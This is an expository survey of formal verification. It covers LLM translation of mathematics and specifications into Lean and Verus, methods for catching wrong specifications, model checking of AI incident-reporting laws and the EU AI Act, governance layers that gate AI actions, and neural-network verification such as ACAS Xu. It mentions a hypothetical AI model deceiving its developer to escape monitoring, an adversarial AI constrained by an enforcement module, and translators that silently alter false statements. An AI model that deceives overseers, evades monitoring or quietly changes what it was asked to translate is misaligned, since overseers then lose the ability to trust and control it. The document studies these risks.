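*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) examines a related fault. It takes 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and pairs each with a false version made by changing a detail. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so a system had "silently corrected" any false step whose translation was provable.

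In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and drew a correct conclusion containing the number 45. The benchmark made the conclusion false by changing 45 to 51. The translator Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in the true version, but declared it to be a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption never holds and the false conclusion follows vacuously.

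All four systems specially trained for such translation made many silent corrections, and those that translated true steps best made the most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training models to produce provable Lean statements also trains them to repair statements they should only translate. Their data are mathematical, but the same habit would be dangerous in safety work. An engineer who asks for a formal version of a false claim about a design needs a false formula, so that the checker can reject it. The benchmark also understates the problem, since it only detects translations that turn a true statement into a false one or the reverse. A system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

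Program specifications are closer to the payments rule. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, a model had to write two conditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, one defining which inputs are valid and the other which outputs are correct for a valid input. The team tested these conditions on known examples, many of them from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every example on 77.8% of the problems, two other leading models did so on 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models on between 21.5% and 25.5%. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee being able to specify it. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct code for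 153 of 187 problems that it specified incorrectly.

Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt, without tools, at translating each textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model. GPT-5.2 itself had reached 21% under the same conditions. The judge rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. Two AI systems other than the judge, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed these and classed only four as translation errors. Nobody examined the accepted translations, so the true error rate could be higher. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data.

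Better translators also change what a rejection means. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the flagged ones are wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. About eleven of every twelve flags are then false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed many in a row may not look carefully at the next one.

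Formalizing safety requirements may still be far from solved, because the terms in engineering documents often lack the settled meanings that mathematical terms have. In November 2026 Shashank had Claude Sonnet 5.5 formalize the requirements of four hardware designs. All 98 formalizations were well formed, but only 44 were equivalent to the interpretation treated as correct. The rest differed from it in timing, in conditions or in how they resolved conflicts. Relying only on proofs of Claude's formulas would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied. The documents contained planted contradictions and ambiguities, so these rates may be worse than in ordinary practice, although real documents have contradictions too.

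### Ways to catch a wrong specification

The simplest check is to collect example runs, some that should satisfy the formula and some that should violate it. For the payments rule, *request, approve, pay* should pass and *request, pay* should fail. If the company doesn't want to reuse approvals, *request, approve, pay, request, pay* should also fail. A formula that requires only some earlier approval would accept this run, so it is too weak. Examples that should fail are easy to neglect. When Agarwal and colleagues tested only with valid inputs and correct outputs, the success rate of GPT-5.3-Codex was 77% instead of 58%.

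Examples miss errors that nobody thought to test for, and some errors are harder to think of than others. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made 943 altered versions of Verus specifications, each slightly too weak or too strong in a known way. Their examples exposed 771 (81.8%), but none of the 72 that were too strict about the output. The team generated the correct outputs by running a program, and those outputs happened to satisfy the stricter specifications too. A company that takes its examples from old payment records could miss the same kind of error. If the manager has always approved invoices one at a time, no record will show that "new approval" forbids approving them in batches.

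**Deliberately broken systems.** An engineer can also break a working model on purpose and check whether it now fails the specification. If we delete the instruction that turns off "approved" after a payment, the repaired payments model becomes the original again. "Some approval" still holds, so it doesn't restrict the reuse of approvals. Fonseca and colleagues' seven-line change to IronFleet was a test of this kind.

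This method, known as mutation testing, finds specifications that are too weak. It does little to detect those that are too strong, because a formula that forbids too much will readily reject broken systems. It can also introduce only faults that the model can represent. If the model omits payment amounts, no change to it will produce a payment of the wrong amount. A broken version that satisfies the formula may be harmless, so a person has to decide whether it matters.

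An engineer can test for vacuity by checking that a payment can happen at all and that the formula would not be true of every conceivable run. In the hardware study, one language model turned the rule that "the producer shall not push while full" into an assumption about a queue's environment. That assumption rules out a push into a full queue, so any property about such a push holds vacuously. The protocol's tests found two vacuous properties among those this model wrote.

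But a formula can be wrong without being empty. "Some approval" passes every vacuity test. Among 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted together with their programs, Wang and colleagues found 104 that were empty. They used examples to expose faults in 1,672. They could not prove 3,765 equivalent to a reference specification written in advance, though a failed proof attempt doesn't always mean the two differ.

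**Translation back into plain language.** Translating a formula back into English lets people who can't read temporal logic compare it with the original requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. One language model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement, and another judges whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the description showed that the specification removed the last one. The first model isn't shown the requirement because a model that has seen it tends to read it into the formula. The tool caught fewer defects when the first model could see the requirement.

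The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewordings, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing edits. In Dafny, one of the four languages, the verifier accepted the specification in all 182 defective pairs. The score was the average of the share of faithful pairs approved and the share of defective pairs rejected. Depending on the language, claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1, while a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 79.6 and 84.0.

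Most of claimcheck's gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, it caught 88.4% of the defects, while a single model given the same list of harmless rewordings and typical errors caught 95.9%. Missing more defects to avoid false alarms is a bad trade for safety work. The advantage also nearly disappeared with the strongest judge the team tried. Comparing the two English texts also can't resolve an ambiguity that they share. For example, "Every payment has an approval" is a fair description of several different formulas.

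The Formal Context Protocol has two language models formalize each requirement separately, then searches for a behaviour that one formula allows and the other forbids. If one formula requires some earlier approval for each payment and the other requires a new approval each time, that behaviour is *request, approve, pay, request, pay*, and the company only has to say whether the second payment should go out. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements revealed a real error, and the protocol certified none of the 244 violated requirements.

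Because of this caution, the protocol accepted only 31 of 104 formalizations without sending a question to a person, even on correct designs. A looser rule accepted 64 but gave five false assurances, and in four of them both models were wrong. Agreement also led to errors when the protocol checked code. It certified three of 33 violations, all in a task where both readings and all three programs shared the same wrong interpretation of an ambiguity.

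**Review by domain experts.** Every other check takes the requirement as given. An accountant can say the rule itself is wrong, for example because it ignores refunds or standing orders. Experts can also answer the questions that the other checks raise. But Tan treats an expert's approval of a formalization as a recorded decision, not as proof that the formalization is faithful.

Results from human reviewers support this. In Zhang and colleagues' random sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of the translations. In two further cases, Lean confirmed errors that most reviewers had missed, one of them a dropped condition without which the statement was false. Reference specifications, which are used to judge others, can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 in their benchmark, reviewed the 61 most suspicious and found probable defects in 36. One of these lacked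 a guarantee, and 11 machine-written specifications had failed to match it. After the team restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 matched.

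## What can model checking show about rules for governing AI?

The question about the payments rule was whether a machine followed it. Legislatures and companies also write rules for people and organisations, and these can be faulty even if everyone tries to follow them. Two rules may conflict, or everyone may obey all the rules and still produce the outcome the rules were meant to prevent. A model checker can search for such faults before the rules take effect.

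### A set of rules as a model

The model has roles, such as an AI developer and a state office, and events, such as discovering an incident or filing a report. Each state of the model records what has happened so far, which duties are open and how much time remains for each. An event can create a duty, discharge it or replace it with another. In New York, for example, the state office may accept a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard then has a different duty until it withdraws the declaration.

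The model also has to include runs in which people break the rules. If nobody in the model could report late, any rule about late reports would hold vacuously. Each rule is a formula that is true of the runs that comply with it. One can then use a model checker to answer four questions about the rules as a set.

- **Can everyone obey all the rules?** It isn't enough to find one run that complies, because a run without any incident satisfies every reporting duty. The useful question is whether the developer can always find a way to comply, whatever happens outside its control and without knowing the future.
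- **Do the rules leave a case open?** The checker looks for a reachable state in which no rule settles what should happen next. The modeller first has to decide what silence means. If everything is permitted unless a rule forbids it, no gaps exist by definition.
- **Can a forbidden outcome occur although everyone follows the rules?** Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but counts only the original training run. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 2 × 10²⁵ in later fine-tuning and remain outside the law. California and New York avoid this gap because their definitions also count fine-tuning.
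- **Can a process get stuck?** Suppose a security team may open the logs only after the legal department has filed a report, and the legal department files only after the security team has explained the incident. Both follow their instructions, and nothing happens.

### Two legal deadlines and a company rule

California and New York both require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define "discovering".

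New York's *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after "a determination" that one has occurred, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under both New York's and California's laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. *Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) makes New York's duties cumulative with those under other laws, so a report to California does not replace one to New York.

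Now suppose a developer adds a rule of its own, that no report goes out before its engineers have confirmed the cause. If ◇≤ₙ p means "p holds within n hours", the rules are:

- New York: □(believe → ◇≤₇₂ filedNY) ∧ □(determine → ◇≤₇₂ filedNY)
- California: □(discover → ◇≤₃₆₀ filedCA)
- Company: (¬filedNY W confirmed) ∧ (¬filedCA W confirmed)

"Filed" stays true after a report is submitted, so an early report also meets a deadline whose clock starts later. The deadlines turn liveness properties into safety properties, because after 72 hours without a report, no later event can undo the violation.

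The checker might print this run:

| Hour | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logs show that an AI model deceived its developer to escape monitoring | *believe* and *discover* occur, and a clock starts in each state |
| 20 | A company committee determines that this was a critical safety incident | New York's other clock starts |
| 72 | Engineers are still looking for the cause | New York's first deadline expires |
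| 120 | Engineers confirm the cause | The company rule now allows a report |
| 360 | | California's deadline expires |

By hour 72 the developer has to break either its own rule or New York's. It can still comply with California's rule by filing between hours 120 and 360, but it couldn't if the investigation took twenty days. The developer can follow all the rules only if its engineers confirm the cause within 72 hours of the first reasonable belief and within 15 days of the discovery. Nobody can guarantee that, so the answer to the first question is no, even though many individual runs comply.

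Either choice could lead to a fine. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. California and New York can both penalise a large developer for failing to report and for failing to follow its own framework. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the developer has put its rule about causes into the framework, every option at hour 72 is a violation. A court might excuse a company that broke its own rule to obey the law, but the formulas don't rank the law above the company's rule.

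The New York formula also depends on how one reads the word "or". It requires the developer to meet both deadlines, so the earlier one applies. On another reading, the developer has to meet only one of them, and in this run it would have until hour 92. If the engineers confirmed the cause at hour 80, the developer could follow all the rules on the second reading but not on the first.

The second reading also has a loophole if a modeller writes it as "one of the two implications holds". A developer that knows all the facts but never makes a formal determination vacuously satisfies "if it determines, it files within 72 hours", so it never has to report. Legislators probably did not want that, which supports the stricter reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the law's final amendment, mentions only the "reasonable belief" standard.

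One way to repair the rules is to restrict what a report may contain instead of when it may go out. The company rule would then forbid any statement about the cause until the engineers have confirmed it. Both states' reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the AI model, but not the cause. Both states also accept amended reports. The developer can therefore file at hour 1 and amend the report at hour 120.

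Another repair keeps the original rule but adds an exception that takes effect 60 hours after the first clock starts. This removes the conflict at hour 72, but the checker would find a new conflict. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death, the developer has to tell an authority within 24 hours, before the exception takes effect. The exception should refer to the earliest deadline that applies.

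Both repairs depend on somebody noticing when a clock starts. *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) counts deception by an AI model as an incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone has to judge whether the logs at hour 0 show such an increase, and the formal model takes that judgement as given.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Once the developer has missed New York's deadline, the formula is false whatever happens next, so a report at hour 73 gives the same result as no report at all. Both states, however, make the penalty depend on how severe the violation is.

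Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses an operator O. O p means "it ought to be that p", O¬p means that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p means that p is permitted. In the standard version, O p is true if p holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation, and at least one ideal alternative always exists. O p can be true while p is false, which represents a breach, but O p and O¬p can't both be true. The developer at hour 72 ought to file and ought not to file, which is a contradiction in this version of the logic.

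The standard version has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when somebody has violated another obligation. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, takes an example from the EU's AI Act and arranges it in a pattern that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. Let c mean that a high-risk AI system complies with the Act, and a that its provider takes corrective action:

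1. O c: the system ought to comply.
2. ¬c → O a: if it does not comply, the provider ought to take corrective action.
3. O(c → ¬a): it ought to be that if the system complies, the provider takes no corrective action.
4. ¬c: the system does not comply.

Lines 2 and 4 imply O a. Lines 1 and 3 imply O¬a, because c holds in every ideal alternative and therefore ¬a does too. These conclusions contradict each other, although the four English sentences seem compatible. Rewriting line 2 as O(¬c → a) removes the contradiction, but the rule then adds nothing, because that formula already follows from O c. So does "if the system does not comply, the provider ought to burn its records".

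José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version of dyadic deontic logic solves the problem with a conditional operator. O(a | ¬c) means that a ought to be the case given ¬c. The logic also separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the system complies, but since it doesn't, the provider's actual obligation is to correct it. The rule against needless corrections, O(¬a | c), applies only to systems that comply.

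The AI Act does not contain the third sentence. Lawniczak adds it as implicit and mentions a suggestion that "need not" would fit better than "must not". With "need not", the contradiction disappears even in the standard logic. Users of an ordinary model checker can also avoid the problem by adding a fact such as "deadline missed" and a separate formula for what must happen then.

### The EU AI Act in a proof assistant

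Lawniczak translated parts of the AI Act into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. Isabelle's tools include Nitpick, which searches for small models in which a set of statements is true or a conjecture is false, and Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs.

The translation covers three of the practices that Article 5 prohibits: manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities and scoring them on their social behaviour. Sledgehammer proved that an example system with the relevant features is prohibited. When Lawniczak left out part of the system's description, Nitpick found a counterexample, which showed that the conclusion no longer followed.

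Lawniczak also encoded two cases in which a breach creates a duty, and Nitpick showed that each set of rules was consistent. In one case, Sledgehammer proved that the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system ought to inform the authorities. Lawniczak then tested whether the same rules obliged the provider to "kill everyone", and Nitpick found a counterexample. This check is sensible because contradictory rules would have implied that obligation too.

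The proofs hold for the encoded rules, which differ from the quoted law. The formal rule on social scoring applies only to systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. Article 5 has no such condition, so the law prohibits some private scoring systems that the formal rule permits. The formal rule on manipulation mentions subliminal techniques but omits the "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that Article 5 also covers. Every check still succeeded. These were first experiments with sample paragraphs, but a compliance tool with the same errors would report to companies that prohibited products were legal.

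The experiments left out time, beliefs, exceptions and vague terms, all of which Lawniczak found in the Act. The reporting example needs at least time and belief. Article 20 also involves belief, because a provider must correct a system that it considers, or has reason to consider, non-compliant.

Even specifying who owes a duty was difficult. Nitpick could not find a model for a logic designed to express agents' actions and duties over time, probably because all of the logic's models are infinite. Lawniczak then tried two extensions of dyadic deontic logic. The first gave each type of agent its own obligation operator and handled breaches well, but could not single out particular agents within a type. The second was more flexible but handled breaches poorly.

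### Proofs about software that enforces rules

A company can also build software that enforces its rules and then prove properties of it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) does this for a commercial system that runs AI workflows. McCann's employer, Mashin, makes the system. The proofs are in Rocq, another proof assistant. In the model, a program can affect the outside world only by issuing directives, such as a call to a language model or a web request. A governance layer runs four checks on each directive, carries it out if all four succeed, and then records it. If a check fails, the program loops forever without doing anything.

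The main theorem states that every program, once governed, is "safe", even if it never ends and whatever the language model answers. The paper defines safety with a flag. The flag is off at first, any governance check switches it on, and an outside effect is allowed only while it is on. A short lemma shows that an effect with no check before it is unsafe, so the definition isn't vacuous.

But this definition is weaker than it sounds, because the check switches the flag on whether its answer is yes or no, and nothing switches it off again. In temporal logic the property is roughly ¬effect W check, which has the same form as "some approval precedes the first payment". A layer that checked once, got a refusal and then carried out all the program's directives would still satisfy it. McCann's layer checks every directive and stops after a refusal, and a separate theorem confirms that a refused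 directive has no outside effect. The assurance therefore comes more from the layer's design and the theorem about refusals than from the main theorem.

McCann's companion paper, *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), proves that the layer doesn't change a program's results when every check succeeds. A refused program never finishes, so the layer gives up liveness to keep safety.

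Both papers assume that Rocq and its libraries are sound and that the running software implements the layer as the model describes it. McCann also assumes that no effect bypasses the directives, for example through a hardware fault. The proofs don't cover whether a language model's output is harmful or whether the company has chosen sensible permissions. To check whether the software matches the model, McCann compared their decisions on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input revealed a bug, and after it was fixed the decisions all agreed. The paper is inconsistent about what this test covered. The abstract refers to the running system, but the limitations section mentions only a reference interpreter.

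In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) aim for a much stronger guarantee. They imagine an AI with unlimited intelligence that tries to cause a catastrophe and controls a system such as a car. Every command must pass through a rule enforcement module on a separate device. The module accepts the command, replaces it with a safe one or does nothing. Digital signatures protect the module and its rules from tampering, and the operating system lets only the module reach the steering and brakes.

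Their proof, which is on paper and not machine-checked, relies on standard assumptions about cryptography and on three others. The AI runs on separate hardware, it attacks only through software and networks, and people can write rules that would prevent disaster if something fully enforced them. In symbols, the last assumption is that there is a set of rules r such that, for every command c and state s,

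rectify(c, r, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

Rectify(c, r, s) is the command that the module sends on after applying the rules. The proof concludes that the module sends only acceptable commands, but most of this is already assumed. The proof adds that the genuine module is running with the genuine rules, which is useful protection against tampering. Wang, Liang and colleagues treat the completeness of the rules as outside the scope of their paper.

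The assumption about rules is demanding because it requires every state to have an acceptable command. A car heading for a wall two metres away at 100 kilometres per hour has none, so the rules must prevent the car from reaching such a state. A model checker could test whether they do by searching for reachable states without an acceptable command. The state s comes from sensors, so it omits any pedestrian they miss.

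The experiments don't test the assumption much, because "stay on the road" is an unusually easy rule to write down. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old language model, had to find a path across small grid maps. It succeeded in 90% of the trials on 3 × 3 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, the success rate was 100% on all sizes.

### Verification in the treaty sense

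Diplomats also speak of verification, but they mean finding out whether the parties to a treaty comply with it, for example through inspections or satellite images. This doesn't show whether the treaty's rules are any good, and a formal proof about the rules can't replace it. Suppose two countries agree to announce every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Model checking might reveal that their rules fail to count fine-tuning, while an inspector might find a data centre where one country is secretly training an AI model above the threshold. Either problem could leave one country facing a powerful AI model that the other hadn't announced.

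The same distinction applies within a country. A proof that the repaired company rule is compatible with both state laws does not show whether the developer files its reports. To find that out, somebody has to compare the company's records with the rules.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Some of its provisions are easy to formalise. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it:

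for every identification i: ¬act(i) W (two different people have confirmed i)

A modeller still has to add the exception for uses such as law enforcement and border control, where national or EU law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. The stop button provision can also be written as a formula, □(stop → ◇halted safely), once engineers have decided what a safe halt is for that system.

Another provision concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must supply the system so that its overseers are "enabled" to "remain aware" of this tendency. A formula such as "the overseer has read a warning" is probably too weak, because people forget warnings. "The overseer is always aware" is too strong, because the law requires the provider to make awareness possible, not to guarantee it. Checking that formula would also require knowing the overseer's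 state of mind, which logs don't record.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing compliance with such duties. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has received adequate training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them for other products. Clear standards would help small firms, which may otherwise hesitate to use AI because they can't tell whether they comply. Without standards, almost every arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its own as the best possible after the fact. But a system can pass every item even if its overseers miss most of its errors, and no list can cover every relevant skill or working condition.

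The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and correctly overrule bad decisions. This tests directly whether oversight works, but it is expensive and requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and a software update or a change of staff may require a new experiment. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

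That trigger seems too narrow for automation bias, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. Checklists suit provisions about things an auditor can see, such as the stop button, and a model checker can prove that a company's process never deploys a system before every item is ticked. The claim that overseers catch errors belongs to the domain knowledge K in the relation S, K ⊢ R, and it needs evidence from people doing the work. An experiment might show that overseers catch 80% of planted errors in their first hour and 50% in their fourth. A modeller could then use those figures to check whether limiting shifts to two hours keeps missed errors acceptably low.

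## What has been proved about machines steered by neural networks?

Unlike the payments gate, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a neural network that steers an aircraft computes its commands using thousands or millions of numbers set by a training procedure. Nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading those numbers, but it is still an exact mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. What a theorem establishes about an actual flight depends on whether the proof covers the network alone, the network in a loop with a simulated vehicle, or a loop that also includes a camera.

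### One pass through a network

A network turns a list of numbers x into another list f(x). Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The usual question about a network alone is whether

for all x in X: f(x) ∈ Y

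where X is a region of inputs, such as "the other aircraft is between one and two kilometres away", and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. The network computes once and stops, so the question involves no runs and no temporal operators. But like a model checker, the tools search for a counterexample, here an x in X whose output lies outside Y.

X contains too many points to try one by one, but each ReLU has only two modes. If we knew every ReLU's mode, the whole network would be a linear function that a standard solver could handle quickly. However, 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every method probably needs exponential time in the worst case. The paper's method temporarily lets a ReLU's output differ from the correct value for its input, and repairs these mismatches one at a time. It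 splits a ReLU into its two modes only after five repairs. In the paper's experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

The best current tools begin by bounding the values a network can produce. For example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because a and b can't both be 1. A better method keeps each bound as a linear function of the input. On this range a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a + b ≤ 1, and the property holds.

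If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the region, here into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and bounds each part separately. This is called branch and bound. Because the bounds over-approximate the network, a bound can fail even when no counterexample exists.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 3,618 questions, 3,373 of them in the main track. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It proved the property in 1,982 main-track questions and found counterexamples in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck,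 decided 3,108 questions without an error. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but no more than 76,000 parameters each.

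Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. They may be correct, but this benchmark cannot show whether they are, because its designers removed almost all images with known counterexamples. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a tool that reports false proofs. On other benchmarks the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers. They rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers.

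### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a table of advisories, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and both speeds. It computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

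Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The table shows six of them.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two variants) | Advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
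| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large difference in height, previous advisory "weak left" | Advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network checked |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples revealed that the specification was too strong. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

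In 2017, the 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computation. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. ACAS Xu is solved as a test of proofs about single networks, but Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions.

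### Closing the loop

To check whether the aircraft can collide, the model has to include the aircraft as well as the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, built a model that advances one second at a time. The network takes the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds as input and issues an advisory. The aircraft then flies for one second, turning at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the cycle repeats. This is again a transition system, but with infinitely many states. The specification is □¬collision, where a collision means being at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart.

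Bak and Tran generously assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys every advisory exactly and immediately. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has only finitely many inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its ReLUs.

The search goes backwards from the collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then goes back another second. If no states remain, the group is unreachable. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active,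 it has found a complete path to a collision.

The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was slow, and the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too late. In another the intruder came from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back.

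These collisions do not contradict anything that Katz and colleagues had proved. The property "never clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead" requires only that the aircraft turn, so a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way satisfies it. Each property also concerns a single advisory, while a path to a collision can contain more than a hundred, each of which changes the next network's input. In one path of 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two numbers describe the same direction. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the properties of the networks (S) and the laws of flight (K) did not imply the requirement (R).

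The generous assumptions make this negative result stronger, because a real system must at least work when its sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight. Simulation could easily have missed the worst cases. An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own assumptions. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when the height difference shrank during the encounter, so most batches of the second kind contained none.

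They also proved that the system with rounding is safe in their model if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But these speeds, about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, are close to the speed of sound, and the system is designed for speeds from 100 feet per second upward. The proof also holds only if the real aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way.

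The model is also limited at such speeds because it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could fly through it between two checks. Bak and Tran mention that known methods can extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Loops in 2025 and 2026

Many newer tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach by the next control step, then repeat the calculation from that new set. Each set is an over-approximation, so it may include states the vehicle can't reach, and this error can build up until the result is useless. Short time spans and small starting sets help limit the error.

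In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on the same 12 closed-loop benchmarks as in 2025. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a car at a safe distance after the car in front brakes. The benchmark covers five seconds, with the network's car starting at a speed between 30 and 30.2 and the car in front between 32 and 32.2. A proof would not cover the sixth second or a car that starts at 35.

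The model can also change to suit the tool. In most of these benchmarks, the controller makes a decision at fixed intervals, every 0.1 seconds for the car, and holds it until the next one. One of the four tools, immrax, can only handle controllers that react continuously, so it analysed a continuous version of each benchmark. A controller that reacts continuously never acts on old information, so proving that it is safe does not prove that one reacting ten times a second is safe.

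A proof without a time limit needs induction. Suppose a set I contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the vehicle cannot leave it in one step:

for all s in I: step(s) ∈ I

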